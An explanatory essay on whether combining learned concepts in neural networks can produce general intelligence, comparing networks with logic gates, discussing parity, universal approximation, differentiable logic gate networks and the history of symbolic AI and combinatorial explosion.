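# Whether combining learned concepts in neural networks can yield general intelligence

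## The argument from combined concepts and the comparison with logic

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple, connected units and learns a task from examples. These networks can recognize objects in photographs, translate languages and write text. Researchers find that units responding to simple patterns feed into units responding to more complex ones, so a network may detect a car by detecting its wheels and windows. Some people infer that larger networks, combining more and richer concepts, will eventually match human intelligence. Constantin (2017), in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, attributed a version of this view to "generally well-informed people" and argued against it. She expected general intelligence to require a conceptual breakthrough that bigger networks alone would not supply.

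Another objection is that logic gates, the tiny switches used to build computers, and written logical rules can also be combined into ever more complex things. Researchers spent decades building AI from such rules and had early successes, but never reached general intelligence. The ability to combine concepts without limit is therefore, on its own, a doubtful reason to expect neural networks to reach it.

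### Networks, training and scale

Each unit in a network does a small calculation. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In many networks, *f* replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An input with a positive weight raises the unit's response, and an input with a negative weight lowers it. The units are arranged in layers. In an image network, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, every later layer receives the outputs of layers before it, and the last layer produces a score for each kind of object the picture might show. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can do entirely different things.

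The weights start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them. Suppose a unit has a single input of 2 and a single weight of 0.5, and ought to output 3 (leaving aside the bias and *f*). It outputs 1, so the error, measured as the squared difference, is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, which here is −8, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. The training program moves the weight against the slope, from 0.5 to 1.3 if the step size is 0.1. The output becomes 2.6 and the error falls to 0.16. Training a real network means doing this to all the weights at once, over a very large number of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes efficiently, starting at the output layer and working backward. The programmers supply the examples and the measure of error, but they do not specify which patterns the units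 between the input and the output should respond to.

Scaling means increasing a system's size, data or computation while keeping its method broadly the same. For a network, size is usually the number of weights, and more computation usually means a larger network, more steps of gradient descent, or both. How much the method can change is a matter of judgment. Joar Skalse, whose essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* collects reasons to doubt that scaling is enough, still counts it as scaling if the network needs a somewhat different architecture. Constantin ranks the invention of backpropagation as a major advance and new architectures, such as the convolutional networks that process images, as minor ones. A workable rule is that scaling can include a new layout of units but not a fundamentally new way of learning.

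General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out the range of cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) quotes a 2014 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts it with narrow skill. Calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess, but a generally intelligent machine could "substitute for humans across the board". The definition concerns what a system can do and doesn't require it to be conscious or to work like a brain.

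### A car and a sum

Composition means building a more complex concept, skill or function out of simpler ones. The simple parts a system starts from are its components. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced composition inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They looked for features, which are properties of the input that some measurable part of the network's internal activity tracks.

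Early layers contain units that respond to edges and lines. Slightly later layers contain curve detectors, each of which responds to arcs at one angle. A curve detector has strong positive weights on simpler line and curve detectors arranged along the arc it responds to, and negative weights on detectors for curves running the opposite way. In effect, it adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point of the arc. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original.

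Circle detectors take input from the curve detectors, and deeper layers contain wheel detectors. A unit in a middle layer responds to cars. Its weights favor windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, also includes car bodies in its description of the same circuit, and notes that no single one of these features can identify the whole car.

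Logic gates compose in a similar way. A gate takes inputs that are either 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. To add two binary digits A and B, a circuit needs two outputs, because one plus one is 10 in binary: a digit to write down and a digit to carry. The wiring is short:

- carry = A AND B
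- sum = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

Each later column has three digits to add, because there may be a carry from the column before. Two copies of the small circuit and one extra OR gate can add them. A chain of these columns can add numbers of any length, and longer numbers require only more copies.

Shannon (1938) designed an adder of this kind using relays, which are electrically operated switches. He also claimed, much more broadly, that relays can automatically carry out any operation that can be completely described in a finite number of steps using words such as "if", "or" and "and". The claim has held up well, and Kansas State University's *Computer Circuits* says that most electronic hardware still uses the same building blocks.

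The two examples overlap. Olah and colleagues report that some circuits in vision networks compute AND, OR and XOR over visual features. XOR means "one or the other but not both", which is also the rule for the sum digit in the adder. The examples differ more clearly in where their wiring came from. Shannon worked out his equations on paper, while gradient descent produced the car detector from labeled photographs.

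### The argument in four premises

The argument from composition infers human-level general intelligence from the way networks combine what they learn. It needs four premises:

1. Networks acquire concepts from data.
2. They combine these concepts in new ways.
3. Their ability to combine concepts improves regularly with scale.
4. Combination at an attainable scale suffices for everything that human-level intelligence does.

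If all four are true, building large enough networks and training them long enough would produce general intelligence. People have disputed each of the four.

Premise 1 requires learned concepts, which are features acquired from data that the network uses correctly across varied cases, including inputs that don't look alike. Constantin, writing in 2017, doubted that networks had any. She distinguished a percept, which is a cluster of similar data points, from a concept, which still applies when the data are collected differently. A collection of small pictures that resemble a stick figure is a percept. The concept "man" should still pick out the same men when a new camera doubles the resolution. Researchers had not yet looked very far into large networks, so her doubt is best read as a description of what they would have to find to show that networks have concepts.

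Premise 2 depends mainly on the word "new". InceptionV1 has a car detector because its training photographs contained cars, so the detector is evidence of composition but not of new combinations. People routinely understand combinations they have never met. Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Frege to chatGPT* that many theorists regard this ability as central to human intelligence because it lets people form an open-ended range of thoughts from finite learning experiences. They add that many researchers dismissed neural networks as models of human cognition because of influential arguments that networks could not explain such behavior. Networks built on the same basic principles have since come to dominate AI.

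Premise 3 is difficult to assess because it is unclear what to measure. Skalse describes a common argument for scaling, in which language models improve smoothly at predicting the next word of a text as their size, data and training time increase. But the early language models GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were already better than people at predicting the next word, and they were plainly worse than people at answering questions. The argument from composition requires models to improve smoothly at combining concepts, and smooth improvement at prediction does not guarantee this.

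Premise 4 claims both that combination is enough and that the required scale is within reach. Skalse's example of a lookup program shows why the second claim matters. The program stores its training text in a table and, for any passage it has seen before, outputs the word that most often came next. Given enough text and storage, it would predict as well as any method can. Nobody thinks it is a route to AI, because it would need more text and storage than could ever exist. We therefore learn very little from knowing that a method works in the limit. The case for neural networks has to include some reason to think that they can reach general intelligence with an amount of data and computation that people can supply.

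The other half of premise 4, that combination is enough, resembles a claim in the scaling debate. Some proponents of scaling hold that a network trained to predict text as well as possible would develop internal circuits for all or most of the tasks that make up intelligent behavior. Skalse calls this premise murky and objects that writing text that would be unsurprising on the internet differs from doing original research. How strong an assumption the premise is depends partly on what human intelligence is like. If intelligence is a large bundle of separate skills, a network might assemble it piece by piece, but if it also depends on some further capacity that directs those skills, combining more concepts could leave that capacity out.

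### The comparison with logic

Researchers can check the first three premises on existing networks by looking for concepts, testing unfamiliar combinations and plotting results against network size. Premise 4 is about larger networks and harder tasks, and people usually believe it because the other three have held so far. The comparison with logic is an objection to that inference.

Skalse makes the comparison with logic through a parody. In the parody, building AI means creating a system that knows enough facts about the world, ways of learning more, and ways of bringing things about. All of this can be written as logical statements, and each added statement brings the system closer to the goal, so a project that encodes enough statements will produce AI. Skalse compares this to a scientist who plans to reach the moon by ladder because the ladder's height increases with the material used.

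The first part of the parody is close to real history. Symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, was good at proving theorems but, as The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* puts it, "proved ineffective in most other domains". Yet its advocates could have offered counterparts to most of the premises above. The components stood for meaningful things and could be combined without limit, including in ways nobody had written down, since a program can draw conclusions its programmers never thought of. Adding rules extended what the systems could do. Still, this did not produce general intelligence, at least at any scale anyone reached.

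The history of logic casts doubt on the inference that because parts can be combined without limit, and combining them has worked so far, combining more of them will be enough for general intelligence. Critics of AI call a close relative of this inference the first-step fallacy, which is treating an early success as evidence that the same method will reach the final goal. The objection does not show that neural networks will fail or that logic gates are too weak to produce intelligence. The computers that run neural networks consist of logic gates, so some arrangement of gates can do anything such a network does.

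A defender of the argument from composition can respond by finding a relevant difference between the two kinds of component, and the obvious candidate is learning. A unit with two inputs, a weight of −2 on each and a bias of 3 has a total of 3 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and −1 when both are. If it outputs 1 for positive totals and 0 otherwise, it behaves as a NAND gate (an AND gate followed by a NOT), and a computer can be built entirely from NAND gates. In his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen admits that this makes the units look like "merely a new type of NAND gate", but replies that learning algorithms can tune the weights automatically, whereas an engineer has to lay out a circuit of gates explicitly. O'Reilly's *Neural Networks*, a chapter for programmers, likewise distinguishes between the weights its readers worked out by hand from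 the truth tables of AND and OR and the weights that a network learns.

Whether this difference matters depends on why symbolic AI stalled. If it stalled because people could not write down enough rules, or the right ones, then a method that finds its own components solves the problem. If it stalled for some other reason, learning may not help. Symbolic systems can also learn. Skalse points to some that learn programs from data and can pick up a rule for transforming text from about five examples, far fewer than a network typically needs. Anyone who rests the case on learning therefore has to explain what gradient descent in networks achieves that learning rules does not.

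The alternative is to accept that the argument needs more evidence. Someone who accepts this can still think that scaled-up networks will probably become generally intelligent, but not that premises 1 to 3 already establish this. They would look for observations that would help tell whether networks will keep progressing or stall as logic did.

### The engineer and the biologist

Informed people who agree about what neural networks can do still disagree about how much to expect from the next, larger network. In 2016, when the most impressive networks recognized images and speech, the blogger Scott Alexander explained this disagreement by contrasting two perspectives, though he disclaimed any expertise.

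To an engineer, classification is one tool among many, much like automated theorem proving. Theorem provers were a real advance, but a general intelligence would also need a motive for proving theorems and a way to use the results. Similarly, a network that recognizes dogs may well become part of some future AI whose core comes from a design that nobody has yet.

To a biologist, the brain is made up throughout of more or less similar cells doing more or less similar things, and it evolved through many small steps. The human frontal lobe, which people associate with planning and the will, probably developed from areas that handled perception in fish. If networks have matched the sensory parts of the brain by doing the same thing for the same reasons, they may need only a few modifications to match the rest. On this view, the relevant difference between networks and logic is that something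 like a network has already produced general intelligence in people.

The argument depends heavily on the words "the same thing for the same reasons", which some of Alexander's readers contested. One pointed out that a decision tree, a much simpler method that sorts cases by a sequence of questions, also has layers of nodes and categorizes in a hierarchy, though nobody thinks it resembles the visual cortex. Another objected that the visual cortex is among the simpler regions of the brain, and that other regions depend much more on feedback connections whose workings are less well understood. The engineer's position also has a weak point, because Alexander's engineer had image classifiers in mind when listing the missing tools. Anyone who defends that position now has to say which tools are still missing from networks that write programs and hold conversations.

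## What simple parts can express and what a method can find

A network may lack an ability because no network of any size could have it, or because some network could but training does not find it. A function is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. It is expressible if some arrangement of the components computes it, and learnable if a given method finds that arrangement with a practical amount of data and computation. Logic gates and network units can express the same functions, so any advantage neural networks have over logic must be in what they can learn.

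### Any function, from either kind of part

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a model of the brain in which every neuron is either on or off. A neuron turns on when the number of its active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs are on. A neuron with two excitatory inputs is an AND gate if its threshold is two and an OR gate if its threshold is one. A neuron that is on by default and has one inhibitory input is a NOT gate. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these neurons could compute any formula of propositional logic, so the earliest artificial neural networks were logic circuits. McCulloch and Pitts gave no procedure for learning the connections from examples.

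A function with binary inputs and a binary output is a Boolean function, and gates can compute all of them. The proof is a recipe. Write out the function as a truth table, with one row for each combination of inputs. For every row whose output should be 1, build an AND that responds to that row alone, with a NOT in front of each input that is 0 there. Then join all the ANDs with an OR. NAND gates are enough on their own, because they can stand in for the other three:

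- NOT A = A NAND A
- A AND B = NOT (A NAND B)
- A OR B = (NOT A) NAND (NOT B)

The matching result for neural networks is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, and which Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved separately the same year. With enough units in a single layer between input and output, a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. For a function of one input, two units that switch on sharply at slightly different points, with equal and opposite output weights, can add up to a narrow bump that is high between the two points and close to zero elsewhere. A row of these bumps with the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

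Both constructions amount to a table of answers. The gate recipe uses one AND for each row that should output 1, and the network uses a couple of units for each short stretch of the curve. They prove that a suitable arrangement exists, but it may be impractically large, and neither proof includes a way to find it from examples.

### Almost all functions are too expensive

A truth table with *n* inputs has 2^n rows, and each row can output 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of *n* inputs. That makes 16 functions of two inputs and 256 of three. For 20 inputs, the number of functions has 315,653 digits.

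There are far fewer small circuits than functions. Suppose a circuit has *s* gates with two inputs each. Every gate performs one of the 16 two-input functions and takes each input from one of the *n* original inputs or from another gate. That gives at most 16(s + n)² options per gate, and at most (16(s + n)²)^s circuits in total. With 20 inputs, this total doesn't reach the number of functions until *s* is about 31,000. A more careful count, which treats two circuits as the same if they differ only in the numbering of their gates, raises the requirement to about 2^n/n gates, or roughly 52,000 for 20 inputs. Shannon published the argument for relay circuits in 1949. Almost all functions need about this many gates because there are too few smaller circuits to compute them all.

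Neural networks face the same limit. A network with a fixed layout and *W* weights of 16 bits each can compute at most 2^(16W) different functions, so almost all functions of 20 binary inputs need at least about 65,000 weights. The requirement doubles with every extra input. No component can express every function compactly, so a method that does well on real tasks succeeds only because those tasks belong to a small and unusual minority of possible functions.

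### Parity

Even a function that can be built from few parts can be hard to find. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. With 20 inputs, half of the 1,048,576 rows of the truth table have an odd number of 1s, so the recipe above needs 524,288 ANDs. No other OR of ANDs can use fewer. If an AND left out an input, flipping that input would change the parity but not the AND's output, and the circuit would give a wrong answer.

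A much shorter circuit computes the XOR of the first two inputs, then the XOR of that result with the third input, and so on through all 20. This takes 19 XORs. Each XOR takes four NAND gates, because A XOR B = (A NAND N) NAND (B NAND N), where N = A NAND B, for a total of 76 gates.

The two circuits differ greatly in depth, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines as the longest path from an input to the output. A deep circuit can build on partial results, while an OR of ANDs must handle each case separately. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1986 result by Johan Håstad that broad classes of functions need exponentially larger circuits if the depth is too small.

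A small neural network can express parity too. For 20 inputs, one layer of 20 units is enough, with weights set so that unit 1 turns on when at least one input is 1, unit 2 when at least two are, and so on. The network then adds up the units' outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1. If seven inputs are 1, the first seven units are on and the sum is 1, while if eight inputs are 1, the sum is 0.

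Gradient descent nevertheless struggles to learn parity. The difficulty is clearest when the answer depends on a secret subset of the input bits, which the network must discover from examples. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so a guess that is wrong about one member of the subset has the same error as a guess that is wrong about many. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved in 2017 that the slope of the error is almost the same whichever subset is correct, and that the difference shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows. In their experiments with 30 bits, training produced no visible improvement over chance.

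A different method solves the problem at once by treating each example as a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which inputs belong to the subset. With 20 inputs and no errors in the labels, about 25 random examples are almost always enough to find the subset. The function and the data are the same in both cases, so whether a function can be learned depends on the method as well as on the function and the components.

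Joar Skalse gives a simpler example in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*. Copying a string of bits takes only one connection per bit, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably copy even numbers. Every odd number ends in 1 in binary, so "always output 1" fits the training data for the last bit as well as "copy the last bit" does. A person would probably guess the copying rule, but the network has no built-in preference for it.

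### Methods that improve without limit

The lookup program from the previous section fails for a similar reason. It keeps improving as its stored text grows, but it gives every word the same chance of coming next after a passage it has not stored. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 passages of ten words. Most of these are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to collect.

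Skalse points out that many respectable methods also improve indefinitely, including decision trees. Decision trees can reach about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test with small color photographs of ten kinds of object, and Skalse says there is no way to get them to 99%. Both claims can be true because trees could reach 99% with unlimited data, but nobody could supply that much.

A random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions, is harder to dismiss than a lookup table. In the comments below the essay, Skalse suggested that an enormous forest trained on the same text as GPT-3 would probably produce impressive output, though not quite as good as GPT-3's. A forest can also approximate any function and would keep improving with more data, yet Skalse doubted that many people would expect a big enough forest to become generally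 intelligent. Seeing language models as something like giant random forests made slow progress toward general intelligence seem plausible to Skalse.

One commenter disagreed and thought a big forest might well work, for the same reasons as a big network. The commenter considered a forest less likely to work, though, because nobody had seen forests improve over such a wide range of sizes and because forests resemble the brain less closely. If forests generalized better than networks, people would also probably have noticed and switched to them. The commenter then asked why intelligence could not itself be a massive collection of simple heuristics. On this view, an argument against networks deserves little weight if it would also prove that people are not intelligent.

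Skalse replied that what matters is how much data a system needs and how well it handles cases unlike its training data. With enough training, a system could do well on familiar cases and still extrapolate very badly. The commenter suggested that predicting text very well might force a network to learn general-purpose representations. Skalse answered that such representations are valuable because they cover new cases, so they lose this value if the network needs examples of every case to learn them.

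By the end of this exchange, the two sides disagreed about rates, which people can measure, and neither was relying on what happens with unlimited data. Since then, developers have favored networks over forests as the basis of language models, which fits the commenter's point that people would notice a better method. This is evidence that networks are more efficient, but it doesn't show how much that efficiency will let them achieve.

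A method that learns from little data can still be impractical if it needs too much computation. Skalse thinks that the symbolic systems that learn from a handful of examples can do so because they strongly prefer simple programs. But searching for a simple program takes too much computation on large problems, which Skalse thinks is why these systems do not work well in practice.

### Functions made of small pieces

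The counting argument puts almost all functions out of reach, so it doesn't explain why networks succeed at all. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and colleagues have developed an answer, which *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) calls sparse compositionality. A function has this property if it breaks down into a network of smaller functions that each have only a few inputs, however many the whole function has. Parity qualifies because a chain of two-input XORs computes it.

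The gain is largest for functions of many continuous variables. To approximate a general function of *n* inputs to within an error ε, standard methods need a number of parameters proportional to

ε^(−n/s)

where *s* measures how smooth the function is. With 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, this comes to about 10^1000. If the function consists of pieces with at most *k* inputs each, a deep network with a matching layout needs a number proportional to ε^(−k/s). For pieces with two inputs this is about 100 per piece. A tree that combines 1,000 inputs two at a time has 999 pieces, so the total is around 100,000, ignoring constants and the way errors build up from piece to piece.

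According to Poggio, every function that a computer can calculate efficiently has this structure, where "efficiently" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The proof unrolls the computation into a circuit of reasonable size whose gates have few inputs each, then converts the circuit into a deep network. This supports the argument from composition, since combining small pieces can produce anything that an ordinary computer can do in a practical amount of time. But because the proof goes through a logic circuit, it also shows that logic gates can express all of these functions.

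The theory's claims about learning are weaker. Poggio argues that each small piece is easy to learn, so a system can learn the whole function piece by piece if the data expose the pieces. Parity shows why this condition matters. If every training example includes the running result after each input, the system only has to learn which inputs to use and how to XOR two bits. If the examples include only the final answer, they give gradient descent almost no useful signal, even though the function is just as compositional. Modern cryptography also relies on functions that are quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. So the fact that a function can be computed efficiently does not guarantee that it can be learned.

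Poggio suggests that predicting the next word of a text exposes the pieces in the required way. This is plausible when the text spells out its reasoning step by step, as a worked solution does, but less so when it gives only a conclusion. Poggio also notes that gradient descent often finds a sparse solution only if the network starts out dense and much larger than the solution needs. If the theory is right, engineers should then be able to delete most of the weights in certain layers of a language model with little loss. Poggio cites early evidence that up to 99% can be deleted in some cases. Successful deletion would confirm that a compact solution exists after training, but not that training will find one for a new task.

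The theory also leaves open whether everything the brain does is efficiently computable. Poggio considers language, abstraction and reasoning natural candidates, but he is less sure about emotions, drives and the regulation of the body. If some part of human intelligence depends on these, premise 4 would need a further argument.

### Circuits that learn their own gates

The online essay *Magna Alta Doctrina* explains why weights make the search for a circuit easier. A wire in a logic circuit is either present or absent, but a weight can take any value in between, so gradient descent can move smoothly from one circuit to another. The essay also stresses that deep networks reuse partial results. If every node has two inputs, a node ten layers up can depend on an expression with 1,024 terms, yet the network computes each shared piece only once. Logic circuits reuse partial results too, as the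 parity chain does, so the difference is that weights can change gradually. To find out how much the component matters, one can keep logic gates and change the method that arranges them.

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, found a way to give logic gates the same smoothness. Every node in their circuits takes its two inputs from randomly chosen nodes in the layer below, and this wiring never changes. Training only selects one of the 16 possible gates for each node. Trying out combinations would be hopeless, since 100 nodes already allow about 10^120 of them. Gradient descent needs slopes, however, and an ordinary gate has none, because its output jumps between 0 and 1 and no gate lies halfway between AND and OR. The method removes both jumps:

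1. Numbers between 0 and 1 replace the bits, and a formula replaces each gate. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of two independent events, AND becomes *ab*, OR becomes *a + b − ab*, and XOR becomes *a + b − 2ab*.
2. Each node gets 16 adjustable numbers, one for each gate. A standard formula called softmax converts them into 16 positive shares that add up to 1.
3. The node calculates all 16 results and outputs their average, weighted by the shares.
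4. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to reduce the error of the whole network.
5. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest share, which leaves an ordinary logic circuit.

Suppose a node receives 0.8 and 0.6, and its shares are 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR. The three formulas give 0.48, 0.92 and 0.44, so the node outputs 0.564. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent raises the share of OR, whose result is above the node's output, and lowers the shares of the other two. Over many examples, most nodes settle on a single gate. To classify an image, the circuit divides its last layer into equal groups, one for each class, and picks the class whose group has the most 1s.

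On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the circuits reached 97.69% accuracy with 48,000 gates and 98.47% with 384,000. An ordinary network with 22.6 million weights reached 98.40%. Replacing the mixtures with definite gates at the end lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The images have 784 pixels, which the experiment reduced to black or white, and almost all Boolean functions of 784 inputs need more than 10^233 gates. Digit recognition is evidently a very unusual function, and gradient descent found a small circuit for it.

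Petersen and colleagues also compared the method with older ones on the MONK's problems, three small logical puzzles. On the second puzzle, a program that learns explicit rules scored 69.0%, the gate network 90.9% and an ordinary neural network 100%. On the third, where some of the training labels are wrong, a decision tree learner scored 100%, the gate network 97.7% and the neural network 93.5%. Training logic gates by gradient descent can work much better than learning explicit rules, but it is not always the best method.

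CIFAR-10 was much harder. The largest circuit, with 5.12 million gates, reached 62.14% accuracy. Two years later, in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) reached 86.29% with 61 million gates. They arranged the gates in small trees and, as ordinary image networks do with their units, applied each tree at every position in the image so that a pattern learned in one place would work everywhere. The larger circuits also had help from a first stage of edge and curve detectors, which the researchers supplied and training did not change.

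### The same gates, arranged differently

Later work kept the same basic gates but changed how training starts, how it represents the choice of gate, and which wires it can use. The CIFAR-10 results below show how much these changes matter. The results are best compared within a single study because the studies prepared the images differently.

| Study | Design | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
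| Petersen and colleagues, 2022 | random wiring | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | trees reused across the image | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | the same, with the older starting values | same design | 76.18% |
| An and colleagues, 2026 | random wiring, 4 layers | 48,000 | 50.56% |
| An and colleagues, 2026 | random wiring, 150 layers | 1.8 million | 47.91% |
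| An and colleagues, 2026 | direct access to the input, 4 layers | 48,000 | 53.59% |
| An and colleagues, 2026 | direct access to the input, 150 layers | 1.8 million | 56.50% |

The change in starting values is the cleanest comparison because it leaves the set of possible circuits unchanged. With the older random values, every node starts as a mixture of all 16 gates, and after several layers the outputs drift toward 0.5. The slopes also shrink, so the early layers barely learn. Petersen and colleagues instead started each node with about 90% of its weight on a gate that passes on its first input, and training replaced this gate wherever another worked better. This change alone improved results by almost nine percentage points. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) changed only how gates are represented during training, which cut the adjustable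 numbers per node from 16 to four. Training then needed 8.5 times fewer steps.

Wiring matters at least as much. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, let gradient descent choose the connections in the same way, with a set of shares for the possible sources of each input. One layer of 8,000 gates reached 98.45% accuracy on MNIST, almost the same as the 2022 method achieved with 384,000 gates. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a related design that also learns the thresholds for turning continuous inputs into bits.

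An and colleagues found that extra layers can do harm. With random wiring, an early gate soon feeds into nearly every output, and the corrections coming back from different outputs fade or cancel. In their alternative, each gate takes one input from the corresponding gate in the layer below and the other directly from the image. Extra layers then helped, although using 37.5 times as many gates raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. Each output in this design has its own chain of gates, much like the XOR chain for parity, and no chain can use another chain's results. An and colleagues also tested a looser design in which gates could choose among 32 results from the layer below. This wiring can express more circuits, including ones that combine intermediate features, but training made worse use of it, and accuracy at 50 layers fell from 56.12% to 55.11%.

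In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that as they widened the circuits by adding gate trees, accuracy on CIFAR-10 leveled off because the trees became more alike. Their measure of how much the trees differed fell from 3.05 to 1.86 as the width quadrupled. Adding a small logic circuit that selects a group of trees for each image kept the trees different and improved accuracy.

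Gate networks are still weak on harder images. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, tested them on a thousand-class collection of shrunken photographs. None matched a small ordinary network beyond 100 classes, and doubling the gates per layer from 256,000 to 512,000 made little difference. On artificial data with a simple structure, gate networks did better than the ordinary network even with 2,000 classes. Brändle and colleagues suspect that the wiring explains the weakness on photographs. After six layers of two-input gates, an output can depend on at most 64 of the 9,216 input bits, while every output of the ordinary network can depend on all of them. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) extends the method to sequences such as text, and Brändle and colleagues report that the resulting translations were comparable to those of an older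 type of neural network.

On these tasks, then, the search method and the wiring matter a great deal, and building the final system from logic gates is no great handicap. But the choice of component is not entirely separate from the search. Gradient descent worked only after the researchers had turned the gates into smooth mixtures, so these systems are a kind of neural network during training and become logic circuits at the end.

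This supports the defender's reply that learning separates neural networks from hand-written rule systems. It also weakens the simplest form of the argument from composition. Every added layer or tree let these circuits express more functions, but in experiments their accuracy rose, leveled off or fell depending on the wiring and the training procedure. The largest of these circuits has 61 million gates and sorts small pictures into ten classes, so nobody yet knows whether gate networks would improve with scale as language models have.

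## How logic-based AI was expected to scale and what stopped it

Researchers began training logic gates by gradient descent only recently, but they have been enlarging hand-written logical systems since the 1950s. The people who built these systems thought that combining symbols would not be enough by itself, and they had theories about how a program should choose among the possible combinations and how much it would need to know. How well the comparison with logic applies to neural networks depends on whether they run into the same difficulties that made those theories fail.

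### Symbols and search

The boldest of these theories came from Newell and Simon, two of AI's founders, whose program was proving theorems in logic by 1956. Their 1975 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, described a physical symbol system, a machine that stores symbols, joins them into larger structures called expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. It can also stand for a process the system can carry out. Ordinary computers come very close to meeting the definition.

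Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organize any large enough physical symbol system to have general intelligence, with about the scope of human intelligence. Newell and Simon considered this an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

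The claim of sufficiency resembles premise 4 of the argument from composition, which holds that combination at an attainable scale is enough. But it is weaker, because it does not limit the system's size or specify how to organize it. A failed program shows only that one way of organizing a system failed. Even a generally intelligent neural network would fit the claim if it ran on an ordinary computer. The history of symbolic AI can therefore be evidence against particular methods and forecasts, but hardly against the hypothesis as worded.

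Newell and Simon proposed a method called heuristic search. To state a problem, one needs a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps the generator produce promising candidates early. Their General Problem Solver, from about 1957, used a heuristic called means-ends analysis, which compares the current expression with the goal and picks an operation that reduces the difference. For example, to solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 12, the program needs to reach an expression of the form "x = a number". The 2x on the right does not fit this form, so the program subtracts it from both sides and gets 3x + 3 = 12. It then subtracts 3 from both sides to get 3x = 9, and divides by 3 to get x = 3.

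Means-ends analysis is not specific to algebra. The same program could work on another subject if given a description of its objects and operations, so progress seemed to require only more descriptions and faster machines. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* quotes Simon's early announcement that machines would, "in a visible future", handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In the 1960s, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

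### Combinatorial explosion

The equation was easy to solve because each step had only one sensible move. If each expression leads to *b* new ones and the solution is *d* steps away, a computer may have to examine about b^d expressions. The table shows how long this would take at a million expressions per second.

| Steps to the solution | 10 choices per step | 2 choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second | less than a thousandth of a second |
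| 12 | 12 days | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 18 | 32,000 years | about a quarter of a second |

If each step of a search offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. A heuristic that cuts the choices at each step from ten to two helps far more. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches to choose a move, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. They argued that intelligence consists largely of avoiding the need to search. They also acknowledged that generating fewer options at each step usually postpones the exponential growth of the search without preventing it.

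In Britain, the council that funded university science asked Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), based on two months of reading and discussion, named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In Lighthill's version of the problem, the number of combinations grows with the number of facts a program has, as well as the number of steps it takes. A program with 1,000 facts can group them into about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. With 10,000 facts, it has about a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many triples.

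Lighthill found that in theorem proving the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. Programs did well only when programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the subject. One such program was DENDRAL, which infers the possible structures of a chemical from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the chemical breaks into. Lighthill considered this dependence on human knowledge a serious setback for the more extreme hopes for AI. British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

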